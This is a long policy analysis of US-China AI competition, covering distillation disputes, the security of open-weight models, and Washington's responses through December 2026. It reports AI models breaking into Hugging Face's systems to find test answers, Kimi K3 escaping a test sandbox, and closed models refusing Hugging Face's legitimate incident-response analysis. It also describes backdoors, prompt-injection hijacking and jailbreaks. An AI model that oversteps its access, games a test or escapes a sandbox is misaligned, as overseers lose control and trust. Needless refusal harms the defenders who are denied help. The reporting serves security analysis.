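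Anyone can download K3, so an independent tester could generate as much text from it as the test required. Anthropic would first have to confirm that it watermarks Claude's text and share the watermark key with the tester. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic反蒸餾奏效 中國Kimi遭爆轉向Google、Meta模型* (2026) that Google has said its defences include ways to recognise models distilled from Gemini.

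Bessent may have meant something looser, such as a Chinese model that repeats an American model's odd phrases or mistakes, or gives the wrong name for itself. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, mentions that Kimi K3 briefly identified itself as Claude when a user named Pim de Witt asked it about the weather in New York.

This is weak evidence of deliberate copying. The internet contains many conversations with Claude, so a lab that trains on internet text will pick up some of them without opening fake accounts. The absence of such slips is also weak evidence that a lab didn't copy, since a careful lab can search its data for the word "Claude" and delete it. A statistical watermark would be poor evidence of who collected the text, because a lab might have got it from a public dataset. Investigators still need account records of the kind Anthropic described to establish that.

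### The denials, and copying in the other direction

Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other companies' models. China's embassy in Washington called the accusation "entirely unfounded", SiliconANGLE reports. The government in Beijing first responded directly on July 27, in the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The ministry said that the American accusations "lack any actual evidence, have no legal backing" and amount to a double standard.

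The ministry had a point about the evidence against K3, because Washington hadn't published any. The ministry didn't address Anthropic's numbers from February and June. It said Washington had ignored the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, which resembles Hancock's argument about timing. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research and training.

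According to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), the American startup Thinking Machines used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for Inkling, a model it released the day before Kimi K3. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, also described the borrowing as going both ways, citing American products built on Chinese open models.

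Moonshot publishes its weights so that others can build on them, so Thinking Machines had permission and didn't need fake accounts. Anthropic, by contrast, forbids competitors to train on Claude's answers and doesn't sell to China at all. Distillation is a normal technique, as the American examples show and even Kratsios accepts, but that doesn't excuse getting the answers by deception.

### Theft or a breach of terms

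A lab that opens accounts under false names and trains a rival model on the answers has broken its contract with Anthropic, which called this a "violation of our terms of service and regional access restrictions". It is much less clear whether this is also legally theft. Caixin Global reports that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough for a company to use in court, which is why the American labs lobbied instead of suing.

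The usual kinds of intellectual property don't cover a model's answers well. American copyright protects the work of human authors, so Anthropic would struggle to claim copyright in text that Claude wrote. A trade secret has to be kept secret, but Anthropic sends Claude's answers to its customers. OpenAI would have a better trade-secret argument about its models' hidden reasoning, which it encrypts and doesn't sell. The false accounts might also count as fraud or unauthorised access to a computer, but neither charge would settle who owns the answers.

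A contract claim would be easier to prove but of limited use. Anthropic would have to produce records it prefers to keep private and, even if it won, collect from a company in Beijing. Bessent could avoid these problems because sanctions don't require a court to find that anyone stole anything. That made the threat practical, but it also meant the evidence might go untested.

Critics answered the accusation of theft by pointing to the American labs' own copyright disputes. On the day of Bessent's television interview, SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was about to start paying authors from a $1.5 billion settlement, reached after a judge found that the company had illegally downloaded and stored millions of copyrighted books. The New York Times has been suing OpenAI since 2023, alleging that it trained on the newspaper's articles without permission.

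Satya Nadella had made the comparison in June, before Kimi K3 came out. He supported the labs' right to train on public data as fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission, but found it "ironic" that they then used their terms to restrict distillation. His criticism applied to OpenAI, even though Microsoft owns about a quarter of the company and would share its profits. He was talking about restrictive terms in general, not defending fake accounts. Jensen Huang defended distillation as "fundamental to intelligence" but also accepted that companies should face consequences for breaking contracts.

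In the book case, the judge found that training on books could be fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic had built such a library and had to pay. By the same standard, a Chinese lab could learn from Claude's answers if it obtained them honestly, but Anthropic could fairly complain about the fake accounts. Anthropic's own conduct makes it an awkward accuser, but that has no bearing on whether the accusation is true.

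Despite the argument over hypocrisy, Amodei and the signatories of the open-weights letter all accepted targeted legal remedies. But the letter applies them to "unlawful" extraction, and the law is unsettled on which kinds of extraction are unlawful. Neither Amodei nor the signatories said whether they meant enforcing contracts against fake accounts or making it illegal to train on a rival's outputs. Those are very different remedies, and Nadella would presumably dislike the second.

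### How much distillation explains

Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told TechCrunch "we know distillation to be a very small factor" and said that everyone does it, including American companies. Neither gave a number. Amodei wants Washington to act against distillers, and Delangue's company depends on people sharing open models.

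If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the total would be 6.8 billion. A large model trains on well over ten trillion tokens, so Claude's answers would make up less than 0.1% of the text. At Fable's list price of $50 per million output tokens, they would have cost $340,000. The labs' complaint about free-riding must therefore be mainly about losing the benefit of research that cost them billions, rather than about unpaid bills.

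Even a small share of the text can matter a lot, because fine-tuning uses far less data than pre-training and a few thousand excellent examples can change how a model behaves. But the figure suggests that most of K3's knowledge came from other sources.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks distillation is becoming less important as Chinese models approach the frontier and training shifts towards reinforcement learning. If distillation were so powerful, he argued, everyone could easily catch up with K3 or Z.ai's GLM by training on those models' answers, and that hasn't happened. This is a good argument that a lab can't reach the frontier just by fine-tuning on another model's answers. It is weaker against what Anthropic described, because Chinese labs were also using Claude to write tasks and mark attempts, both of which help with reinforcement learning.

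K3's design can't have come from Claude either, since a model's answers don't show how its developer built it. Moonshot did that engineering itself. The company claims that the new architecture gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from the same amount of computing, The Decoder reports, though that figure may be generous.

Other evidence suggests some copying. K3 did much worse at hacking and mathematics than on popular benchmarks, and The Decoder noted that both gaps could be signs of distillation. In April, Kratsios had warned that distilled products could appear to match American ones on "select benchmarks", according to ASIS International. American models often refuse to help with hacking, so their answers would contain few good examples for training another model. But a model from a lab that copied nothing and concentrated on coding could have the same weaknesses.

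In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz judged the model "somewhat distilled" and about six months behind the best closed models overall, with its pre-training further behind than its post-training. Using American models in post-training would produce that pattern, but so would Moonshot being unusually good at post-training.

The history of the gap between American and Chinese models doesn't settle whether copying drove Chinese progress. By SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. K3 was 5 points behind Fable 5. SCSP warns that convergence "does not establish causation". The gap also tripled in a year when, by OpenAI's account, DeepSeek was still copying, which would be odd if copying were the main driver of Chinese progress.

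Amodei and Delangue could both be partly right. If distillation only improved the last stage of K3's training, it might have contributed very little to what the model could do and still have saved Moonshot a month or two, when the whole gap on broad public measures in July was three to four months. The evidence fits that account better than the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable, but it can't show how many months distillation saved. To measure the effect properly, Moonshot would have to train the same model with and without the American outputs and compare the two.

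The American labs' new defences may provide a rougher test. In October Anthropic reported preliminary evidence that its defences had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data, according to 自由時報. In November OpenAI said that one kind of attack on its models' hidden reasoning had worked 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies' figures come from their own tests.

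On November 26, Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot was finding it harder to get training data from Anthropic and OpenAI and had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. If that is true, Moonshot thinks the data is worth some effort to get, which is weak evidence against Delangue's view. Reuters didn't identify the models. Some of Google's and Meta's models are open-weight, and Moonshot could run those on its own machines without deceiving anyone.

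By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models when Moonshot released its weights in November, compared with 95 days for K3. But Moonshot had launched the model in October, so it had probably finished most of the training before the defences took full effect. The next flagship, Kimi K4, should be more informative. If it falls much further behind, Amodei will have a stronger case. But Moonshot may also be short of computing power by then, and the people who spoke to Reuters thought losing its overseas servers could by itself delay K4 until the middle of 2027.

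## Whether Chinese open-weight models are a security risk

Kimi K3 could be unsafe even if Moonshot copied nothing to build it. An American company that uses the model might lose data to China, or build its products on a model that someone had sabotaged. Other people might use the model to attack hospitals or banks. A bank can protect its own systems from a flawed model by refusing to run it, but criminals could still use the model to attack the bank. In July, both sides often answered worries about the risks to users with arguments about the risk of attacks, and vice versa.

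### Data leaks and unsafe files

Huang responded to worries about backdoors by arguing that companies can customise a downloaded Chinese model and control what it can reach by running it in "sandboxes", according to Axios, which mostly paraphrased him. A sandbox is a closed-off part of a computer system where software can use only the files and connections that the owner allows. Sandboxing works well against data leaks and unsafe files that come with a model, but is much weaker against hidden flaws in the weights or outsiders who trick the model.

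Data leaks are mainly a danger of using a Chinese developer's own service. VentureBeat mentions two early failures at DeepSeek. One security firm, Wiz, found an exposed database, and another, NowSecure, found weaknesses in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Neither problem was in the model's weights. When a firm hosts an open-weight model privately, no data goes back to the developer, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noted in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The software around the weights could still send data out, particularly if the firm uses the model as an agent with tools such as a browser or email. A sandbox without an outside connection prevents this.

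Downloading a model carries a separate risk, because the weights come with configuration files and need other software to load them. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers library that could let a malicious configuration file run an attacker's code on the machine loading the model. This risk has little to do with China, since a criminal could as easily upload a doctored copy of an American model. Loading the model in a sandbox limits the damage. TechRepublic also advises companies to record each model's source, version and file hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file.

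### Hidden behaviour in the weights

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that someone trains into the weights and that appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. For example, an attacker could train a model that detects network intrusions to ignore any traffic carrying a certain mark. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which sums up years of research funded by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. They warn that such behaviour stays dormant during normal testing, so a model can pass every ordinary test and still have a backdoor.

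Huang told Axios that openness makes AI more secure because outside researchers can inspect the models, but they can inspect only part of what matters. Nvidia, which offers Kimi K3 on its own website, lists the size of the model's training data and the way Moonshot collected it as "undisclosed". The venture firm Sequoia Capital wrote in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that "an open-weight model is not necessarily an auditable model", but added that it was not alleging a backdoor in Kimi or any other Chinese model.

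Detection tools have improved but are far from being able to certify a model as large as K3 as clean. Microsoft has built a scanner that searches for triggers that aren't known in advance. It detected 36 of 41 models that researchers had sabotaged and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). But the largest model in that test had 14 billion parameters, and K3 has 200 times as many. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context.

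Another method is to monitor the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to misbehave, without looking for the trigger. In controlled experiments on sabotaged models, this distinguished almost perfectly between models that were about to misbehave and those that were not. A company can do this with a downloaded model but not with a closed one, which is a point in Huang's favour.

Customising is a less reliable defence. Reese and colleagues found that existing methods can make a backdoor less dangerous but can't guarantee that it is gone. A law firm that trains Kimi on contracts might weaken a backdoor by accident, but would have no way of knowing whether it had.

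Nobody has publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to a Rest of World report summarised in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). The security company HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 closely and found no sign of a China-specific backdoor, according to Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* This is only weak reassurance, because a good backdoor is hard to find. But Moonshot would lose most of its foreign customers if someone found one in its models, and the backdoors that American officials cite as a reason for restrictions are so far hypothetical.

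### Insecure code and political bias

A more ordinary problem is that some Chinese models write less secure code in politically sensitive settings. When the security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 prompts that mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, the model produced up to 50% more insecure code. In an example from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, R1 wrote faulty software for handling payments, and its output described the software as following PayPal's best practices. CrowdStrike signed the open-weights letter on the first day, so it probably did not want to discredit open models in general.

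CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this. It suggested that training R1 to follow Communist Party values had unintentionally linked certain words with bad behaviour, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*. The TrojAI researchers call such accidental weaknesses "natural" trojans and warn that attackers can exploit them much like planted ones. An accidental flaw can harm a company that uses the code about as much as a deliberate one.

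The consulting firm Booz Allen tested whether four Chinese models wrote different code when the user appeared to work for the US government. Three of them wrote code with more flaws for the government user, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder did worst, adding about 130% more vulnerabilities than it did for a neutral user, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote more secure code for the government user. But Kimi K2.5, the earlier Moonshot model on which Anysphere built Cursor's coding model, had the fewest vulnerabilities overall, fewer than Claude. Booz Allen said its evidence did not show backdoors or intent.

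Running a model in a sandbox doesn't protect against insecure code it writes, because programmers put that code into their products. They have to review and test it, as they should with code from any model.

Developers can adjust a model to remove a known fault, such as censorship, much more easily than a flaw nobody has found. DeepSeek's censorship is in the weights, so a private copy keeps it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A second model, which developers had made from the first, said the evidence showed that the camps existed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Rest of World that developers can train the censorship out.

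### How easily outsiders can take control

An attacker can plant instructions in the emails, documents and web pages that an AI agent reads. If the agent follows them as if they came from its user, the attacker has hijacked it. The most quoted evidence that Chinese models are bad at resisting hijacking comes from *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released on September 30, 2025.

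CAISI, the AI testing center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on the American frontier models it tested. R1-0528 was the most secure DeepSeek model in the test. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

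The same evaluation found that when testers used a common jailbreaking technique to get round the models' refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Although this result is often quoted with the previous one, it measures responses to malicious requests from the user, not from a hidden attacker. It is mostly evidence about misuse, so a firm whose own staff are honest faces little risk from it unless the firm offers the model to the public, for example in a customer-service chatbot.

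R1-0528 was more than a year old when Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and a newer Chinese model has resisted hijacking much better. On July 8, 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks it tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to design attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, but fewer than the American closed models. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so the results apply to a private copy, not to Z.ai's service.

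No government tester appears to have published a similar result for Kimi K3. The British and American assessment of July 23 covered only the model's ability to hack. The results for DeepSeek and GLM differ too much from each other to predict K3's, so a company that wants to give K3 access to its email would have to run its own tests on the agent.

Isolation helps only partly against hijacking. Cutting an agent off from a company's email keeps it from leaking messages but also from answering them. Firms can compromise by letting an agent read messages but requiring a person to approve anything it sends. Sandboxes can also fail. In August a security company reported that Kimi K3 had got outside a British government test environment, as American models had done before, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

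### Misuse by other people

Developers can't monitor or withdraw a model once its weights are public. They can train it to refuse harmful requests before release, but AISI points out that anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily.

Some Chinese models refuse very little. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build a working software attack without giving a reason. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the hacking or biology tasks set by SaferAI, a nonprofit, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Closed models can also have weak safeguards. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, found hundreds of ways to bypass the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini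 3.1 Pro, but xAI and Google can fix their models because customers reach them only through a server.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint government tests. On average it got about halfway through the simulated company network. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had succeeded in six or seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence of the risk to a well-protected bank, but many small businesses and town councils are not well protected.

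Moonshot responded to this concern by removing hacking material from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said it did this so that the open release would not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). This is better than relying on refusals because users can't unlock knowledge that a model never learned, though someone with enough data and computing power could still teach the model.

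Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills was small compared with the model's progress since Kimi K3. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of attacking real software flaws. A version of K3.1 Pro without the cut solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. The new model usually refuses direct requests for help with an attack, but Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found those refusals very easy to get round.

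On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Moonshot kept to its stated aim, since closed models had reached that level first. But the aim still lets the company release models with nearly any hacking ability that Anthropic's or OpenAI's models already have, including abilities that the American companies offer only with safeguards.

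### Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers

The signatories of the letter that Nvidia published on July 24 wanted defenders to have models as capable as those of attackers, and expected open models to let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. Moonshot makes much the same case, adding that open models can help organisations check older software that gets little attention.

The argument is plausible for software, because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. If defenders find one first, a fix can reach millions of machines within days. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

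Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called that overstated. He pointed out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, which does security work itself, agreed that attackers have the advantage in one respect, because they need only one weakness while defenders have to protect everything (Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026)). Attackers can keep exploiting a flaw on any system whose owner hasn't installed the fix, and some owners never install it.

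Amodei's main example in his July 27 post for Anthropic was biological weapons. He worried that sufficiently capable models might let someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could cause a pandemic. He wrote that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

The signatories wrote about cybersecurity and never mentioned biology, so they don't answer this point. But Amodei was describing what future models might do, and the published tests don't show that Chinese models can do it yet. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than American models. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows weak safeguards rather than an ability to help make a weapon. Openness may well help defenders in software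 and attackers in biology. If so, a single rule for all open-weight models would be wrong for one of the two fields, and the tests of dangerous abilities that Amodei proposed would be a better basis for deciding what to restrict.

AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. In July it estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, and in December it found roughly the same gap. During this lag, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. This works only if the closed models will help defenders.

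### The Hugging Face incident

Closed models failed to help Hugging Face that month. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had broken into Hugging Face's systems the week before. The models were looking for the answers to a test OpenAI was giving them. OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test and took about ten days to notice the problem, according to Mishcon de Reya. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to the police before it knew which models were responsible.

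Hugging Face's staff needed an AI model to examine the attacker's real commands. The closed models they tried first refused, so they used GLM-5.2. "The attacker was bound by no usage policy," the company wrote (quoted in Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

Sherman argued that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of the means to defend itself. This is probably too strong, because Hugging Face could still have downloaded a less capable American open-weight model, and Sherman considered only the closed models that had already refused. But the incident shows that a ban can weaken security as well as raise prices, and that a company might not discover the security problem until it is under attack.

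The incident disproves the claims that closed models are always enough for defence and that keeping weights closed prevents serious incidents. It doesn't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Researchers would need to count both the attacks that open models made possible and those they helped to stop, which is difficult because criminals rarely say which model they used. This incident provides no example of an attack made possible by open models, since the attacking models were closed.

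The Hugging Face staff also benefited from the weakness that SaferAI criticised, since GLM-5.2 would examine an attack for any user, including a criminal. Mishcon de Reya would like closed-model developers to relax their restrictions for professionals who accept accountability in return. If Anthropic and OpenAI could do that quickly enough to help a company during an attack, the case for relying on GLM-5.2 would be much weaker.

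### What a ban on American use would change

The best security argument for a ban is that it would reduce the risk to American firms. A company that stopped using Chinese models would no longer have to worry about a backdoor from a Chinese lab or code that gets worse when a prompt mentions Tibet.

A ban would also be a crude way to achieve this. Firms can already avoid sending data to China by running their own copies, and they would still have to guard against hijacking and insecure code from any model they used instead. A ban would treat a sandboxed model that sorts invoices the same as one that writes software for a power station, where an undetected flaw could do far more harm. In their letter of July 22, the startups accepted stricter rules for government and critical infrastructure, which would cover most cases where a hidden flaw matters to national security. Just Security opposed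 both banning the models and ignoring the risks, and wanted the government to gather evidence through testing first.

Enforcement would be uneven. Large companies and hosts would mostly obey, but a firm may not know that a supplier's software contains a customised Qwen model. HiddenLayer's study found features of DeepSeek-R1's design that can identify the model. An inspector could look for such features in a suspicious model, but would first need the model file.

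A ban would do almost nothing to prevent misuse, as Amodei argued, because copies of Kimi K3 are already public and criminals would ignore the rule. K3 is so large that a small gang would probably have to rent machines or access to run it, so American hosts could make misuse a little harder by checking their customers. That would not require a ban, and the gang could still use a host abroad.

Security professionals, however, would obey a ban. Mishcon de Reya notes that closed services often refuse work such as testing a client's systems, even when the tester has written permission, and that running open weights locally is the only reliable way to do it. A ban could therefore leave attackers with the best Chinese models and push defenders onto weaker ones. Once a model is public, defenders can only fix their systems before attackers find the flaws. Protection against future models has to come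 before release, through testing or through cuts to the training data, preferably much deeper than Moonshot's.

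## What Washington and Beijing did after July

As of early December 2026, Washington does not appear to have punished any Chinese developer for distilling an American model, and American companies can still download and run Kimi K3. The government acted against Chinese technology companies in other ways. It ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek, sanctioned five Chinese firms over alleged theft from Google, and blacklisted seven companies in Southeast Asia because they might divert advanced chips. Beijing drafted export controls that could eventually limit which Chinese models foreigners can download.

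In August the New York Times reported that administration officials Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick had spent weeks debating whether to intervene much more aggressively in the market for open-weight models, according to The Decoder's summary. They considered imposing sanctions, putting the Chinese developers on a trade blacklist and banning American cloud companies from dealing with them. After an outcry from Silicon Valley, where executives had coordinated their arguments through private messages and video calls, the administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive.

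The newspaper cited more than half a dozen current and former officials from government and industry. People in the industry had reason to credit their own campaign, and an official might rather say that the administration had listened to business than that it was worried about upsetting Xi Jinping. Later events allow a rough check of the story.

### The August framework

The administration's new framework for reviewing advanced AI models did not restrict Chinese ones. It lets companies choose to submit closed models before release for government review on agreed security terms. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework depends on developers wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A person familiar with the discussions said, "China doesn't care about that."

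Axios also reported a clause stating that nothing in the framework should be interpreted as restricting open models after their release. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so the public knows of the clause only through that reporting. The clause limits how officials can use the framework, but it doesn't take away Treasury's power to sanction Moonshot or Commerce's power to write supply-chain rules. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that restricting the use of Chinese models was "an access and procurement fight" that officials were still negotiating separately.

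This was disappointing for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had proposed mandatory testing of the most capable models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the framework could give Chinese open-model companies a "boost". That seems a little strong, because American labs can decline the review, though those that sell to the government may not feel free to.

Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. His reading fits the New York Times account, since one of the main arguments Nvidia and its allies had made in July was that a few closed labs might control AI.

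### The order against DeepSeek

While the industry was debating a possible ban, the Department of Homeland Security had already issued a narrower one, ordering federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they had. The department made the order public on October 19. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) gives the order's original release date as July 24, the day Nvidia and Microsoft published the open-weights letter.

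The administration had an unpublished order against one Chinese developer in force when it stepped back from restricting private companies, which qualifies the New York Times account of a retreat. The order rests on a 2018 law about the security of federal purchasing. It was probably in preparation before Kimi K3 came out on July 16, because an interagency council had to review evidence and make a recommendation first.

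The order covers 102 agencies, including Treasury, Justice and State, according to *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). It exempts national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions. The stated worry was that sensitive federal data could end up in China. No public record showed that any agencies had been using DeepSeek, so the removal may have involved little work.

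The order probably matters more to companies that sell to the government, because it also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". If a startup adapted a downloaded DeepSeek model and built it into a tool for processing farm loans, the Agriculture Department would have to stop buying the tool, even if the startup's copy sent nothing to China. The startup could still sell it to private banks. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the order does not affect private computers or personal use, and that products built on DeepSeek will be hard to track.

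The founders who wrote to the administration on July 22 had said they could accept stricter rules for government systems, and the order is close to that. It is much narrower than the dispute over Chinese models, because it names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. It does not stop Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai from supplying models to civilian agencies.

### Sanctions for a different theft

Also on October 19, Treasury added five Chinese companies to a sanctions list for intellectual property theft. The case had nothing to do with distillation, so these were not the sanctions Bessent had threatened. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the companies had links to a former Google engineer accused of stealing Google's intellectual property.

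Treasury imposed the sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. One of the five targets was a Beijing venture fund, also known as Miracle Plus RMB Fund I. The sanctions block the fund's property and prohibit Americans from dealing with it, except to import goods, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), a sanctions blog post. At the same time, Treasury issued general licences that permit some transactions the sanctions would otherwise forbid.

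The case shows that the administration was willing to sanction Chinese firms over stolen technology, even with another meeting between Trump and Xi a month away. It differs from the case against Moonshot because the files the employee took from Google were confidential, while the answers Anthropic sends its customers are not secret. OpenAI's encrypted reasoning would be a closer parallel, and less than three weeks before the sanctions, OpenAI had publicly accused people linked to Moonshot of extracting it. Treasury may not have had time to act on that accusation, but two months later it still doesn't appear to have done so.

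### The November dispute over chips

In November the administration's argument about China was mostly about Nvidia's chips. Axios reported on November 11 that Bessent had confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room over inaction on a suspected diversion of chips involving Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore. According to Axios's sources, cited in a second report that day, Lutnick was stalling curbs on chip sales to China even though Trump had approved action three times. Raw Story's *Trump’s cabinet turns on Lutnick for stalling China AI chip crackdown* (2026) notes that the administration disputed the account of Bessent's challenge.

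Nine or ten days later, after travelling to Asia with Trump, Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that "the remote access has been curtailed," according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). By remote access he presumably meant Chinese companies renting American chips in data centers outside China.

Commerce then put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, in a rule filed on November 23. The rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced computing hardware. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule does not state that they have diverted any. Commerce will, by default, deny licences for exports to them.

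*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no-sell" list in June 2025. Commerce acted about seventeen months later. The same source describes one of the seven listed entities, apparently Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Even if that is right, Commerce listed the subsidiary over chips, and the listing doesn't restrict Alibaba's Qwen models.

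Chip restrictions can still hurt a Chinese AI developer more than restrictions on its models. Moonshot gives its weights away, but it needs computing power to train its next models, and Reuters' sources thought losing its overseas servers could delay Kimi K4. Washington had moved closer to what Amodei asked for in July by acting on chips and leaving the models alone.

### What was in force in December

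The table shows where things stood in early December 2026 for an American company that ran a downloaded Chinese model on its own machines.

| Measure | Status | Effect on that company |
|---|---|---|
| Federal order against DeepSeek | In force | Can't sell DeepSeek-based products to civilian agencies without an exception |
| Entity listing of Z.ai | In force since before July | Limits what it can send Z.ai, but companies still use the models |
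| Sanctions on five firms in the Google case | In force since October | None, unless it deals with those firms |
| Entity listing of Megaspeed and six others | In force since November | None |
| Framework for reviewing advanced models | Voluntary | None |
| Sanctions on Moonshot or an Entity listing | None announced | None |
| Entity listing of DeepSeek | Approved in 2025, apparently never published | None |
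| Ban on hosting or using Chinese models | None announced | None |

Congress had not passed a ban either, as far as public reports show. The Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, the bill on distillation that a House committee advanced in April, does not appear to have become law. Some states had acted earlier. Awesome Capital's June blog post *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026) mentions bans on DeepSeek "across multiple state governments". Such bans mostly apply to the governments' own devices, so they are more like the federal order than a rule for private companies.

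There is less evidence of the promised help for American models. On November 20, two senior House Republicans were still urging Trump to support low-cost American alternatives, which suggests they thought the administration had not yet done enough.

### Why the threat came to so little

The industry's campaign best explains why the broadest proposals did not go ahead. A ban on cloud companies dealing with Chinese developers would have hurt Microsoft, Amazon and hundreds of startups. They objected loudly in the last ten days of July, and Jensen Huang met both Lutnick and Trump in person. The administration changed direction soon afterwards, and the framework's clause on open models was what the companies had wanted.

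That campaign doesn't explain why Moonshot escaped sanctions, though. The open-weights letter accepted targeted action against unlawful extraction, and Huang thought companies should face consequences for breaking contracts. Bessent could have sanctioned Moonshot, issued a general licence letting American firms keep using Kimi K3, and told the signatories that he had done roughly what they asked. Some would still have complained, but getting 270 companies to sign a letter defending Moonshot would have been much harder.

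Diplomacy explains more of the timing. Industry officials told the New York Times they expected no hard measures before Xi's visit in September. After that month's summit, Axios reported that the two governments would begin a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. The DeepSeek order became public only in October, nearly three months after its date. The Commerce Department filed the Megaspeed listing just after Trump returned from his November meeting with Xi in Shenzhen.

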